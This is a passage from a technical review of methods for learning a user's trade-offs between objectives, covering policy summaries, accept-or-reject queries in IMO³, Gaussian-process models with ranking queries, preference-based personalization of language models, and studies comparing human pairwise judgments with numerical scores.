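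No published study appears to have tested weighted trajectory sets on people, and the paper by Shao and colleagues is purely theoretical. The closest evidence comes from research on policy summaries, which are short collections of clips showing what an agent does.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, asked 74 people to pick the better agent in each of three pairs of agents playing the video game Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. The experiment compared two ways of choosing which clips of the agents to show. One group saw a separate five-clip summary of each agent, made by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which selects moments when the choice of action matters most to the agent's expected score. These participants often failed to identify the better agent. Some thought the best one looked indecisive, probably because of one clip of its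 frog hopping back and forth between logs.

The other group saw clips of the two agents disagreeing. To make these, the algorithm follows one agent until the other would act differently, then lets both continue from the same position. It selects the cases where the agents end up in positions of very different value. This group did significantly better on all three pairs.

In a second experiment, 45 people answered questions about agents driving on a motorway. By coincidence, the HIGHLIGHTS summary of an agent trained to keep its distance showed it only in the bottom lane. Participants then did badly on a question comparing it with an agent trained to drive fast in that lane. Clips of disagreements could mislead too. In some, an agent trained to leave space ahead had an empty lane and drove faster than the other agent, which made it look less careful. In both experiments, participants' confidence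 did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary, so those who saw the less helpful clips apparently didn't realize it.

Weighted trajectory sets could have a similar weakness, because the planner compresses each policy separately. The driver might see one route in fog and the other in sun, even if the weather is the same on both. The weights would prevent a misunderstanding only if the driver considered them, and the clips in these experiments had no weights. The sets can also be larger than the summaries that Amitai and Amir used. With six objectives, each policy may need seven trajectories, so one question could include fourteen.

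People also differ in how they fill in what a summary leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people infer an agent's policy from examples in different ways in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit those ways can improve their accuracy. Letting users choose what to see may also help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants were better at finding an agent's faults when they could request clips of particular situations than when they watched a fixed set of highlights.

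*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to comparing sets, because its users compare groups of trajectories. It limits suggested groups to eight trajectories, since larger groups could be hard for people to compare. The work includes a user study, but its simulated user prefers the group with the higher average reward, with some noise, and skips the question if the rewards of the two groups overlap too much. The simulations therefore assume that people can average over a group, which they would also need to do to compare weighted trajectory sets.

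## Asking for a verdict on one policy at a time

With six objectives, a comparison can show the user fourteen trajectories. Wang and colleagues' method, IMO³ (interactive multi-objective off-policy optimization), shows a system designer the estimated value vector of just one policy, instead of trajectories, and asks whether the policy is acceptable.

The accept-or-reject question comes from how companies test product changes. A designer proposes a policy, runs it on live traffic for perhaps two weeks, and adopts it if it beats the policy already in production. Otherwise the designer proposes another. Each attempt is slow, and the designer can't easily tell beforehand which trade-offs are feasible. IMO³ keeps the accept-or-reject decision but replaces the live test with estimates from old records.

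Shao and colleagues call this a "strong query model" because the user gives feedback on the quality of a single policy. The verdict is absolute in that the user isn't shown a second policy for comparison, but it isn't a numerical score.

### A comparison with an unseen option

For a policy with value vector V and a designer with weights w, IMO³ assumes

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·V)),

where w·V is the personalized value. The Bradley–Terry formula differs only in having uᵢ − uⱼ, the difference between two options' utilities, in place of w·V. If uⱼ is zero, the two formulas are identical. A verdict is therefore a comparison with an option worth zero that the designer never sees. Shao and colleagues make their zero explicit, as the do-nothing policy, whereas here it exists only in the designer's head.

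If this implicit baseline is the production policy, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the formula fits only when that policy is worth zero, for example because the value vectors record improvements over it. Otherwise the estimates can go badly wrong. Suppose the driver judges routes against a baseline worth 6.5. The driver accepts A, worth 6, about 38% of the time and B, worth 7, about 62% of the time. A planner that assumes a baseline of zero infers values of −0.5 and 0.5:

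4w₁ + w₂ = −0.5
w₁ + 3w₂ = 0.5

The solution is roughly (−0.18, 0.23). The planner concludes that the driver dislikes speed and recommends B instead of C.

The planner can fix this by adding an artificial objective on which every policy earns 1 and whose weight accounts for the baseline. Verdicts on A, B and C then determine all three unknowns, the two weights (1, 2) and the baseline 6.5. This requires verdicts on one more policy than before.

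### When the baseline moves

A constant term can't account for a baseline that changes during the questioning. Suppose the driver's baseline is 6.5 when the planner asks about A and 7.5 when it asks about B. If the driver accepts each about 38% of the time, the planner rates them as equally good, even though B is better. Comparing A and B directly would avoid this error because the baseline cancels.

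There is some evidence that people's standards change. Pronk and Denissen (2020), in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, showed single people pictures of potential partners one at a time and asked them to accept or reject each. Across three studies with 778 participants, the chance of acceptance fell by 27% on average from the first picture to the last. The first study showed the pictures in random order, so a decline in their quality can't explain the drop there. Dating is very different from choosing a policy, and the effect may not be the same size for policies.

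The mix of cases can also shift a person's standard. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants began to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare. By analogy, a designer who sees fewer and fewer bad policies might start rejecting mediocre ones. But the shift can go the other way. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually report a rare target less readily, and the direction of the shift can depend on whether they are told after each answer if it was correct.

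IMO³ has some protection here, although Wang and colleagues don't describe it that way. It draws every question from the same distribution, so the mix of policies doesn't change systematically, and gradual drift affects them all alike. If the planner in the example asked about A and B in random order, and each baseline applied to half of the answers about each policy, the driver would accept A 28% of the time and B 50%. The inferred difference would be 0.94, close to the true difference of 1.

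### From old records to a recommendation

IMO³ deals with one-step decisions. Given a context, such as a reader opening a news site, the policy picks an action, such as an article to recommend. Each logged record contains the context, the action, the reward on every objective, and the old policy's probability of choosing that action.

The planner estimates a new policy's value vector by reweighting these records, a method called inverse propensity scoring. If the old policy showed an article 20% of the time and the new one would show it 60% of the time, each record of it counts three times. An action that the old policy almost never took could get a very large weight, so the planner caps the weights at M, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. The planner could also predict rewards with a fitted model (the direct method), or use the records to correct such a model's errors (the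 doubly robust estimator).

The full procedure is as follows.

1. Draw L weight vectors at random and compute the best policy for each, using the estimated values.
2. Decide how often to show each of these L policies.
3. For T rounds, draw a policy with those frequencies, show its estimated value vector and record the verdict.
4. Find the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate).
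5. Compute the best policy for those weights.

Only step 3 involves the designer. If the policy has separate probabilities for each context, steps 1 and 5 are linear programs, which standard software solves quickly.

### Choosing the questions by G-optimal design

Step 2 uses a G-optimal design, a set of frequencies that makes the planner's worst prediction as precise as possible. Let αᵢ be the share of questions about policy i, whose value vector is vᵢ, and let

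G = Σ αᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

If every answer is equally noisy, the variance of policy i's estimated utility is proportional to vᵢᵀG⁻¹vᵢ divided by the number of questions. The design is the set of shares that minimizes the largest of these variances over all L policies.

For the driver's three routes, the best design spends half of the questions on A, half on B and none on C.

| Share of questions | A's variance factor | B's variance factor | C's variance factor |
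|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| One third each | 2.40 | 2.31 | 1.29 |

The driver wants route C, but its value vector is about 0.59 times A's plus 0.64 times B's, so answers about A and B already reveal C's value.

The worst factor is 2 because there are two objectives. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* that, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the smallest achievable worst factor equals the number of dimensions, which here is the number of objectives. The shares that achieve this minimum also maximize the determinant of G, which is an easier problem to solve. With k objectives, at most k(k + 1)/2 policies need a positive share, so with six objectives the planner can ignore all but 21 of its candidates.

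The technique also works for comparisons, using differences between value vectors instead of the vectors. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) selects comparison queries this way. For the driver, the design would assign a third of the queries to each of the three pairs.

The design in IMO³ treats all verdicts as equally noisy, which isn't quite right for logistic answers. It favors policies with large value vectors, and a designer with positive weights may accept those almost every time, so the planner learns little from the verdicts. The problem is small if utilities lie between 0 and 1, as the theory of IMO³ assumes, because the logistic curve is nearly straight there. But the chance of an "acceptable" verdict then ranges only from 50% to 73%, so the designer would accept even the worst policy half the time.

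Wang and colleagues also tried versions that adapted the questions to earlier answers. None of them did better.

### Two sources of error

IMO³ aims for low simple regret, the utility of the best policy minus that of the policy it finally recommends. Poor policies shown along the way don't count. With high probability, simple regret is at most

L exp(−Δ²c²T / (2g)) + 2‖w‖ √(kM² ln(2k/δ) / (2N)).

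The exponential term is the error from asking too few questions. Here Δ is the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, c is the smallest relevant slope of the logistic curve, and g is the worst variance factor, which the design reduces to k. The square-root term is the error from having only N logged records, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and δ sets the permitted chance of failure.

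The exponential term shrinks slowly. With 500 candidates, two objectives, a gap of 0.1 and a slope of 0.197, it takes about 95,000 verdicts to bring the term down to 0.05. (The last step of the proof also drops a factor of 2, which would raise this to about 102,000.) After 100 verdicts the term is about 495, although no policy can have a utility above 1. The term is this large partly because the proof assumes the maximum loss of 1 whenever the planner misses the best candidate, even if it picks one that is almost as good.

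Asking more questions does not reduce the square-root term. With 20,000 records, a cap of 10, weights of length 1 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.30, and halving it requires four times as many records. It includes a factor of 2 because estimates from the records may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

The two errors are separate because the designer judges the estimates shown on the screen. Bad data therefore don't distort the weights, but they worsen the planner's choice of candidates and final policy.

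### Experiments without people

No person answered a question in the experiments. For each run, Wang and colleagues drew random weights for an imaginary designer and generated the verdicts with the logistic formula. They used four problems:

- ZDT1, a standard artificial benchmark with two objectives;
- the design of a car's front structure for crash safety, with three objectives;
- investment in 48 stocks, trading off gain against volatility;
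- news recommendation on Yahoo, trading off clicks against the diversity of the articles.

IMO³ chose its questions from L = 500 candidates. One baseline showed random policies, and another showed the best policy for newly drawn random weights in each round. The third was a form of Thompson sampling. It drew weights that were plausible given the answers so far, showed the best policy for them, and finally recommended the average of all the policies it had shown. A version of IMO³ with the true value vectors served as a reference.

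With 20,000 logged records and a varying number of questions, IMO³ matched or beat the three baselines on all four problems. Showing the best policies for random weights also did fairly well, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from step 1 rather than the optimal design. The gap between IMO³ and the version with true values stayed roughly constant as the number of questions grew, as the bound predicts. With 100 questions and a varying amount of data, every method that relied on estimates performed poorly on small logs compared with the version that used true values, but the gap closed as the logs grew. The direct and doubly robust estimators did about as well as or better than inverse propensity scoring on the three problems where the researchers compared them.

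Each result averages 500 runs, which limits the effect of chance. A bigger concern is that the simulated designer answers using exactly the formula that IMO³ fits, with a baseline fixed at zero. The experiments show that the planner can recover weights from answers that follow this formula, but not whether people answer this way.

### What one answer is worth

The driver's routes show how much the information in a verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose the planner uses n answers with logistic noise to estimate how much better B is than A.

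| Question | Variance of the estimated difference | Answers needed, relative to comparing |
|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | 5.1/n | 1 |
| Verdicts, half on each, baseline 6.5 | 17/n | 3.3 |
| Verdicts, half on each, baseline 0 | 3,008/n | about 590 |

Even with a well-placed baseline, verdicts are less efficient for this purpose because each route gets only half of the answers and the errors of the two estimates add up. With a baseline of zero, the driver would almost always answer "acceptable", rejecting A about once in 400 answers and B about once in 1,100.

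Comparisons aren't always more informative than verdicts, though. Comparing A with a route half as good on both objectives would reveal nothing about the driver's weights, whereas verdicts on the two would show where each lies relative to the baseline. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove that neither kind of feedback is more informative in general. They estimate an unknown parameter from random samples correctly labelled "good" or "bad". Comparisons can still locate the parameter when every label is the same. For exponential distributions, however, comparisons reveal nothing about the parameter, while labels locate it quickly.

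They also show that the baseline need not be known. Pairing every good sample with every bad one gives comparisons in which the baseline cancels. Ten accepted and ten rejected policies would give 100 comparisons from 20 answers, though the comparisons would be far from independent. The method requires correct answers and a constant baseline.

### Verdicts and scores in later work

Research on reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, has mostly applied verdicts and scores to single runs, called trajectories. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, score each run by the sum of its rewards and estimate the reward of each step by least squares. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, replace the score with a single "good" or "bad"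 and use the same logistic formula as IMO³.

Their goal is a policy that earns "good" as often as possible, which can differ from the policy with the highest personalized value. A policy whose runs are always worth 1 earns "good" 73% of the time. A policy whose runs are worth 5 or −1 with equal chance has a higher average value of 2, but earns "good" only 63% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) keep the usual goal of a high expected total reward and ask for a thumbs up or down on each of m equal parts of a run. Their regret bound contains the factor exp(R/(2m)), where R is the largest possible total reward. For R = 10, the factor is about 148 with one verdict per run and 2.7 with five. They prove that a factor of nearly this size is unavoidable, because the verdict is almost always the same when the reward is far from zero. With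 numerical scores, dividing the run into parts barely helps.

Verdicts are also used to train language models. In Kahneman–Tversky optimization, as *SLIME* (2026) describes it, people label single outputs "desirable" or "undesirable", and the training formula measures each output against an explicit reference point. The algorithm estimates that point from the training data, so it doesn't have to be zero, but it may differ from the one the person had in mind.

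Few later papers seem to have used verdicts to choose among policies with several objectives. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) studies how to estimate value vectors from logged data, but it optimizes a whole set of trade-offs instead of asking a designer about one policy at a time. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) treats learning the objectives and learning the preferences as one task, as IMO³ does, and describes asking people to pick their favorite among several options as the most common technique.

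## Comparing, ranking and clustering policies when preferences are not linear

A weighted sum can't represent some ordinary preferences. Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, plan routes for people with limited mobility. Between two points in Osdorp-Midden, a district of Amsterdam, they find seven routes on the Pareto front, meaning that no other route is shorter without having more crossings, or has fewer crossings without being longer.

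| Length in metres | 568 | 574 | 586 | 603 | 703 | 928 | 1,335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra metres for one crossing fewer | – | 6 | 12 | 17 | 100 | 225 | 407 |

A traveller with linear preferences will walk up to a fixed extra distance to avoid each crossing. If that distance is 50 metres, the 603-metre route is best, because avoiding one more crossing would add 100 metres.

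Suppose a traveller can manage at most three crossings, and the best route for her is 928 metres long. She is asked to choose between the routes with four and eight crossings. She can manage neither, so she picks the one with eight because it is 135 metres shorter. A planner that assumes linear preferences infers that she would walk less than 34 extra metres to avoid a crossing. It then rules out every route with fewer than five crossings, including the best one. Her answer was truthful, so the error comes entirely from assuming that her preferences are linear.

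Zintgraf and colleagues assume only that utility never falls when an objective improves. This assumption covers the traveller with the limit of three crossings, but the planner can no longer use the linear method's shortcuts, such as assuming that a coin flip between a policy and staying at home is worth half as much as the policy. The planner has to estimate a whole unknown function from a few answers.

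### A Gaussian process as a model of utility

A Gaussian process describes the utility of each value vector with a normal distribution. The mean is the best guess of the utility, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that guess is. The kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two value vectors are correlated. With the kernel that Zintgraf and colleagues use, the correlation is near 1 for policies with almost the same values and falls towards 0 as their values become more different. An answer about one policy therefore also changes the estimates for similar policies.

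The model assumes that the user compares two utilities after adding random noise to each. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the chance of preferring policy 1 to policy 2 is

P = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the planner knows nothing about policies P and Q, so their utilities are uncorrelated and each starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The user prefers P. If the noise is negligible, P's mean rises to 0.56 and Q's falls to −0.56. If the utility of a third policy R has a correlation of 0.8 with P's and none with Q's, R's mean also rises, to 0.45, even though the user has never seen R. With noise of σ = 0.5, P's mean would rise only to 0.50.

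There is no such simple formula for many overlapping comparisons. Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution around them. Gaussian processes for pairwise answers remain the standard choice in many methods of this kind, according to *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

To choose the next policy to show, the planner computes each candidate's expected improvement,

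E[max(u − b, 0)],

where b is the estimated utility of the best policy so far. Candidates gain from a high mean and also from high uncertainty, because only the chance of beating b counts and a bad result costs nothing. In the example, b is 0.56. R has an expected improvement of 0.30, and a policy S that is unrelated to P and Q has 0.18, so R comes next. If later answers reduced R's standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.3 without changing its mean, its expected improvement would drop to 0.07 and the planner would try S.

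The planner considers only achievable policies. Zintgraf and colleagues worry that invented options would raise unrealistic expectations and waste the user's time. Some of the linear methods, however, depend on invented options.

### Four ways to ask

Each session starts with two policies and adds one at a time. The user can respond in four ways, which produce different numbers of comparisons for the Gaussian process. The counts for seven policies are as follows.

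| Query type | What the user does | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Compares the latest winner with the new policy | 6 |
| Full ranking | Inserts the new policy into a sorted list | 6 |
| Clustering | Picks the best and sorts the rest into a better and a worse group | 12, if each group has three |
| Top-rank | Ranks the top three and leaves the rest in one group | 6 |

A ranking of N policies yields N − 1 comparisons, one for each pair of adjacent policies. In clustering, the best policy beats each of the three in the better group, and each of those beats all three in the worse group, which gives 3 + 9 = 12 comparisons. In top-rank, two comparisons order the top three policies, and four more place the third above each of the rest.

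Six pairwise rounds and a ranking of seven policies both give six comparisons, but the ranking's comparisons contain more information. If the first policy wins every pairwise round, the other six could be in any of 720 orders, whereas a ranking gives the full order. Later pairwise answers are also easier to predict when policies arrive in random order, since the seventh policy has only a one in seven chance of being the best so far. With error-free answers, the six pairwise rounds give 4.7 bits of information on average and the ranking gives 12.3 (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss).

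The ranking takes more work, however. The planner records only six comparisons, but the user has to make others to find where each policy belongs. Even a user who always starts from the middle of the list may need 14 comparisons to sort seven policies.

### Using the fact that more is better

A basic Gaussian process doesn't know that utility rises with each objective. Zintgraf and colleagues supply this knowledge in two ways.

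The first is a starting guess. The planner begins with a linear function that gives all objectives equal weight, instead of a mean of zero everywhere. The answers can still make the estimate nonlinear.

The second is a set of virtual comparisons. For routes A, B and C from the earlier example, the best conceivable point combines the highest speed with the most scenery, (4, 3), and the worst is (1, 1). When the planner selects C, with values (3, 2.5), it also records that C is better than (1, 1) and worse than (4, 3). The user never sees these comparisons, because any increasing utility function gives the same result.

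In simulations with five objectives and little noise, both additions helped. The linear guess greatly improved early performance by directing the search to promising policies. But when the planner kept it throughout, performance eventually fell below that of a planner with no guess. Dropping it after five queries avoided this. The virtual comparisons had no such drawback, and combining them with a temporary linear guess gave the best results.

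Virtual comparisons still don't guarantee an increasing function, since the model can place C between the two extremes and yet score a slightly worse version of C above C. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) guarantees an increasing function by replacing the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks whose weights are all positive, so raising an objective can never lower the output. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

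On six simulated problems, this model found better solutions than the Gaussian process. It did worse without monotonicity but still beat the Gaussian process, so monotonicity explains only part of its advantage. A linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear, and worse on the other problems.

### Simulated users and job offers

Zintgraf and colleagues first compared the query types on simulated users with five objectives. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of curves, some rising in steps and others following a cubic. In 100 runs at each of two noise levels, pairwise questions took the longest to find a good policy, and their final policies were the worst. Full ranking generally did best, although with high noise its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant.

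The researchers attribute the difference to better estimates of the whole utility function, which help the planner choose what to show next. The simulation also favours rankings in a way that may not carry over to people. It draws fresh noise for every policy in the list at every step, so it re-tests all the earlier ones, while a pairwise question re-tests only the latest winner. A person adding an eighth job offer to a sorted list would probably leave the other seven in the same order.

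The user study gave less clear-cut results. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk chose among 50 job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. They answered for a persona whose tastes the researchers had described in simple words. The study left out top-rank queries and gave each participant one minute with each of the other three query types, in random order.

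In that minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. By the calculation above, eight ranking steps give about 18 bits and fifteen pairwise rounds about 8.5. All three types still led to jobs of similar utility, and much of the extra information from ranking is about the order of the jobs below the top choice.

Most participants found the effort acceptable for every type of question, though they complained slightly more often about ranking. They felt best understood when answering pairwise questions, but for a real decision tool they put ranking first most often and last least often. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised the researchers. It was also the closest to judging policies one at a time, since it asked people to sort most jobs into good and bad.

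This complicates the case for pairs, which rests largely on their being easy to answer. People can find a question easy and still prefer one that keeps the earlier options in view. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that rankings were popular because they gave users more control and let them see how new items compared with old ones. The result doesn't count in favour of scores, however, because a ranking is still a set of comparisons. (The next section covers experiments on scoring against comparing.)

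### Traffic in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method with the city of Amsterdam, which uses simulation software to test traffic-control policies for critical intersections. They simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas, running each of 256 settings ten times. The eleven objectives were delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. After they removed settings that were no better than another on any objective and worse on at least one, 75 remained.

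Two municipal experts searched these 75 with both query types and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First query type | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 in 4:06 minutes | 20 in 2:37 minutes |
| Ranking queries | 8 in 1:43 minutes | 12 in 6:14 minutes |
| Preferred type | Ranking | Ranking |

Rankings took about half as many queries as pairwise questions, but they didn't reliably save time, because each expert spent longer on whichever type came first. Both experts arrived at the same setting with rankings and at different settings with pairwise questions. That is encouraging for rankings, but there were only two experts, and nobody knows which setting either would have chosen after studying all 75.

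Speziali and colleagues, who again worked with the city, found in interviews that people with limited mobility would not interact with a route planner more than a couple of times. Their method therefore lets the user look at a route, name the objective to improve, and then choose between the new route and the current favourite.

The researchers compared steering with the pairwise version of the Gaussian process method. For 300 simulated users choosing among 30 options, steering led to better options in the first few rounds, but the Gaussian process method then caught up. The Gaussian process method also has a longer initial wait, because it needs the full list of candidates before it can choose one. Computing the seven routes in Osdorp-Midden took 70 seconds, while steering took 4.7 seconds per route. Steering's early lead may come partly from the extra answer the user gives in each round.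 The comparison did not include rankings.

### Comparing language-model responses

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents a way to learn a user's trade-offs from comparisons of language-model responses. Existing models score each response on attributes such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the user has a hidden weight for each attribute, with the weights summing to 1. Utility is the weighted sum of the scores, so it is linear in them, although the scores can depend on the text in complicated ways.

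The planner keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It picks the pair of responses for which the two answers are as close to equally likely as possible, so that either answer is evidence against about half of the possibilities, weighted by probability. This resembles binary search, except that the planner keeps the half that disagrees with the answer. It multiplies the probability of weights that agree with the answer by 1 − γ and of those that disagree by γ, then rescales. With γ = 0.2, a wrong answer lowers the probability of the true weights by a factor of four relative to weights that agree with that answer, and later correct answers can reverse this.

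The usual alternative multiplies by the logistic probability of the answer. Oh and colleagues show that this can fail even when the user makes no mistakes. Suppose the true weights are (0.1, 0.9), and in nearly all questions the two responses differ only in the first attribute. The user always picks the response that has more of it, as anyone with a positive weight would. But the logistic formula assumes noisy answers, so it makes these choices more probable the larger the first weight is, and enough of them push the estimate to (1, 0). The answer to a single question in the pool shows that the first weight is below 0.2, but it has too little effect on the estimate to offset the others.

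The researchers tested both updates on simulated users. For text summaries, they measured how often the estimated weights predicted the wrong answer after 20 questions.

| Questions and update | User makes no errors | About 23% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halving questions, γ update | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Random questions, γ update | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Halving questions, logistic update | 25.6% | 25.7% |
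| Random questions, logistic update | 15.7% | 13.2% |

With the logistic update, choosing questions carefully made early predictions worse. Many of the possible questions could distinguish the true weights in this test from nearby weights, which makes differences between methods easy to see. The full method also performed best in tests with weights spread across the whole range.

Oh and colleagues' method requires someone to supply the attributes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn them from many earlier users' comparisons, then estimate a new user's weights. Asking about the most uncertain pairs achieved in 15 questions an accuracy that took more than 40 questions with random pairs. They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, estimating each person's weights from 15 answers. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers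 preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with 960 participants, some playing a persona and others following their own tastes. Its method picks a response from a fixed pool. It treats every answer the user gives as correct and discards all weights that contradict that answer. If contradictory answers leave no weights, it uses the best logistic fit instead.

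Among those who followed their own tastes in questions about food, the chosen response beat the model's default 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. With randomly chosen pairs, it won 73% and 77% of the time, and a response picked without any comparisons won 44%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for comparisons rather than from how the pairs were chosen. For images, the choice of pairs made little difference to this group, with win rates of 82% and 79% after 20 comparisons. The researchers suggest exploring rankings as a form of feedback next.

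Other recent work changes the model of the user. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces linear weights with a neural network trained on the user's answers. The network steers the language model as it writes two responses, one following the current estimate of the user's taste and the other favouring wording whose appeal is uncertain. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) models answers as unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar, whereas the formulas above depend only on the gap in utility.

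A system with many users can also learn from earlier ones. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor with six teaching styles, such as proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions and sees two answers to each. The system starts every new student from a summary of earlier students' preferences. Regret includes the shortfall of both answers. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) also selects among fixed personas, but from a large generated pool, and applies evidence from one query to related ones.

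On three groups of new simulated students, the tutoring system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret of showing random pairs. A simpler version without the data from earlier students removed 27% to 30%. RUCB, which pooled everyone's answers and ignored the question, removed 17% to 34%.

Puech and colleagues also calculated how well a linear rule would do if it knew each student's best weights from the start. It removed 81% to 85%, so for these students, learning the weights in 24 questions was a larger obstacle than the assumption of linearity. A language model played the students. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers matched each other 70% of the time.

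## How accurately and quickly people compare and score

In theory, a planner that can ask for scores has little reason to ask for comparisons, because it can compute them from the scores. If a driver scores route A at 6 and route B at 7, the planner can subtract to learn that the driver prefers B and by how much. Processing data can never add information to it (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so comparisons computed from scores can't give the planner more information than the scores did.

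The theorem applies to comparisons that the planner computes. It applies to comparisons that people make only if people also score both options in their heads and subtract one score from the other.

### Seven tasks

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk that test this assumption. Each had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare the same items in pairs. In five experiments, they estimated how much of a box a circle filled, people's ages from photographs, distances between American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph, and the frequency of a piano note. In the other two, they judged taglines for a product and the relevance of images to the search "Internet".

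The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. For taglines and images, which have no correct answer, "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other. The same team published a second version of the results a year later in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). Where the versions differ, the later figure follows the arrow.

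| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 18% → 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% → 20% | 84 s | 305 s → 144 s |
| Spelling | 40% | 46% → 42% | 144 s → 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% → 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% → 44% | 31% → 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Image relevance | 22% → 31% | 27% → 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

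If people compared by scoring first, both groups should have made about the same number of errors. But direct comparisons were more accurate on all seven tasks in the first version, and on all but taglines in the second. So the data-processing inequality still holds for any given set of scores, but those scores don't determine how people would have compared the items directly. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Someone who guesses "35" for both a 34-year-old and a 36-year-old produces a tie, though a planner that asks for scores would get such ties too.

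The revisions shrink the accuracy gap for distances from 29 percentage points to 3. With about 50 people in each group, the sampling error of the new gap is 2 or 3 points, so it could be chance. The 11-point gap for circles is too large to be chance. The text around the later table doesn't explain the changes. Someone may have mixed up the entries, since 144 seconds appears in both versions, first as the time for comparing spelling and then as the time for scoring distances.

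Comparing was faster than scoring on every task in both versions. In the second version, scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. These times cover whole tasks, though, and the comparing group may have given fewer answers. If the ten photographs appeared as five separate pairs, each comparison took 6.2 seconds and each age estimate took 7 seconds.

### Coarse answers against noisy ones

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while an answer on a 100-point scale can carry up to 6.6 bits. Errors reduce both, so comparisons have to be accurate enough to make up for their lower maximum. If both answers to a comparison are equally likely beforehand, it carries 0.67 bits at a 6% error rate but only 0.03 bits at a 40% error rate.

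To weigh the two, the researchers used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It is the normal-noise model that Zintgraf and colleagues used, except that σ now measures the noise in the perceived difference between two items instead of the noise in each. For items i and j with hidden qualities wᵢ and wⱼ,

P(i preferred to j) = Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers model a score as the item's quality plus normal noise with its own standard deviation, σ_c.

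Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or pairs. The 2014 theorem concerns the mean squared error per item that the best possible method would make in the worst case. For scores, this is exactly

d σ_c² / n.

For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008 κ d σ² / n and (5/κ²) d σ² / n.

Here κ is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one when two items are as far apart in quality as the model allows. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better. That depends only on the noise and the range of qualities.

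The theorem's constants are so loose that it rarely shows whether comparisons or scores are better in a real case. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 2, it guarantees that comparisons are better only when the typical error of a score is above 33, which would make the scores worthless, and that scores are better only when their typical error is below 0.02.

Suppose the planner wants to know how much better route B is than route A. If the true difference is 1 and σ is 1.5, the driver picks B about 75% of the time. The estimate from n comparisons then has a variance of about 4.2/n when n is large. If the driver instead gives n scores, half to each route, the variance is 4σ_c²/n.

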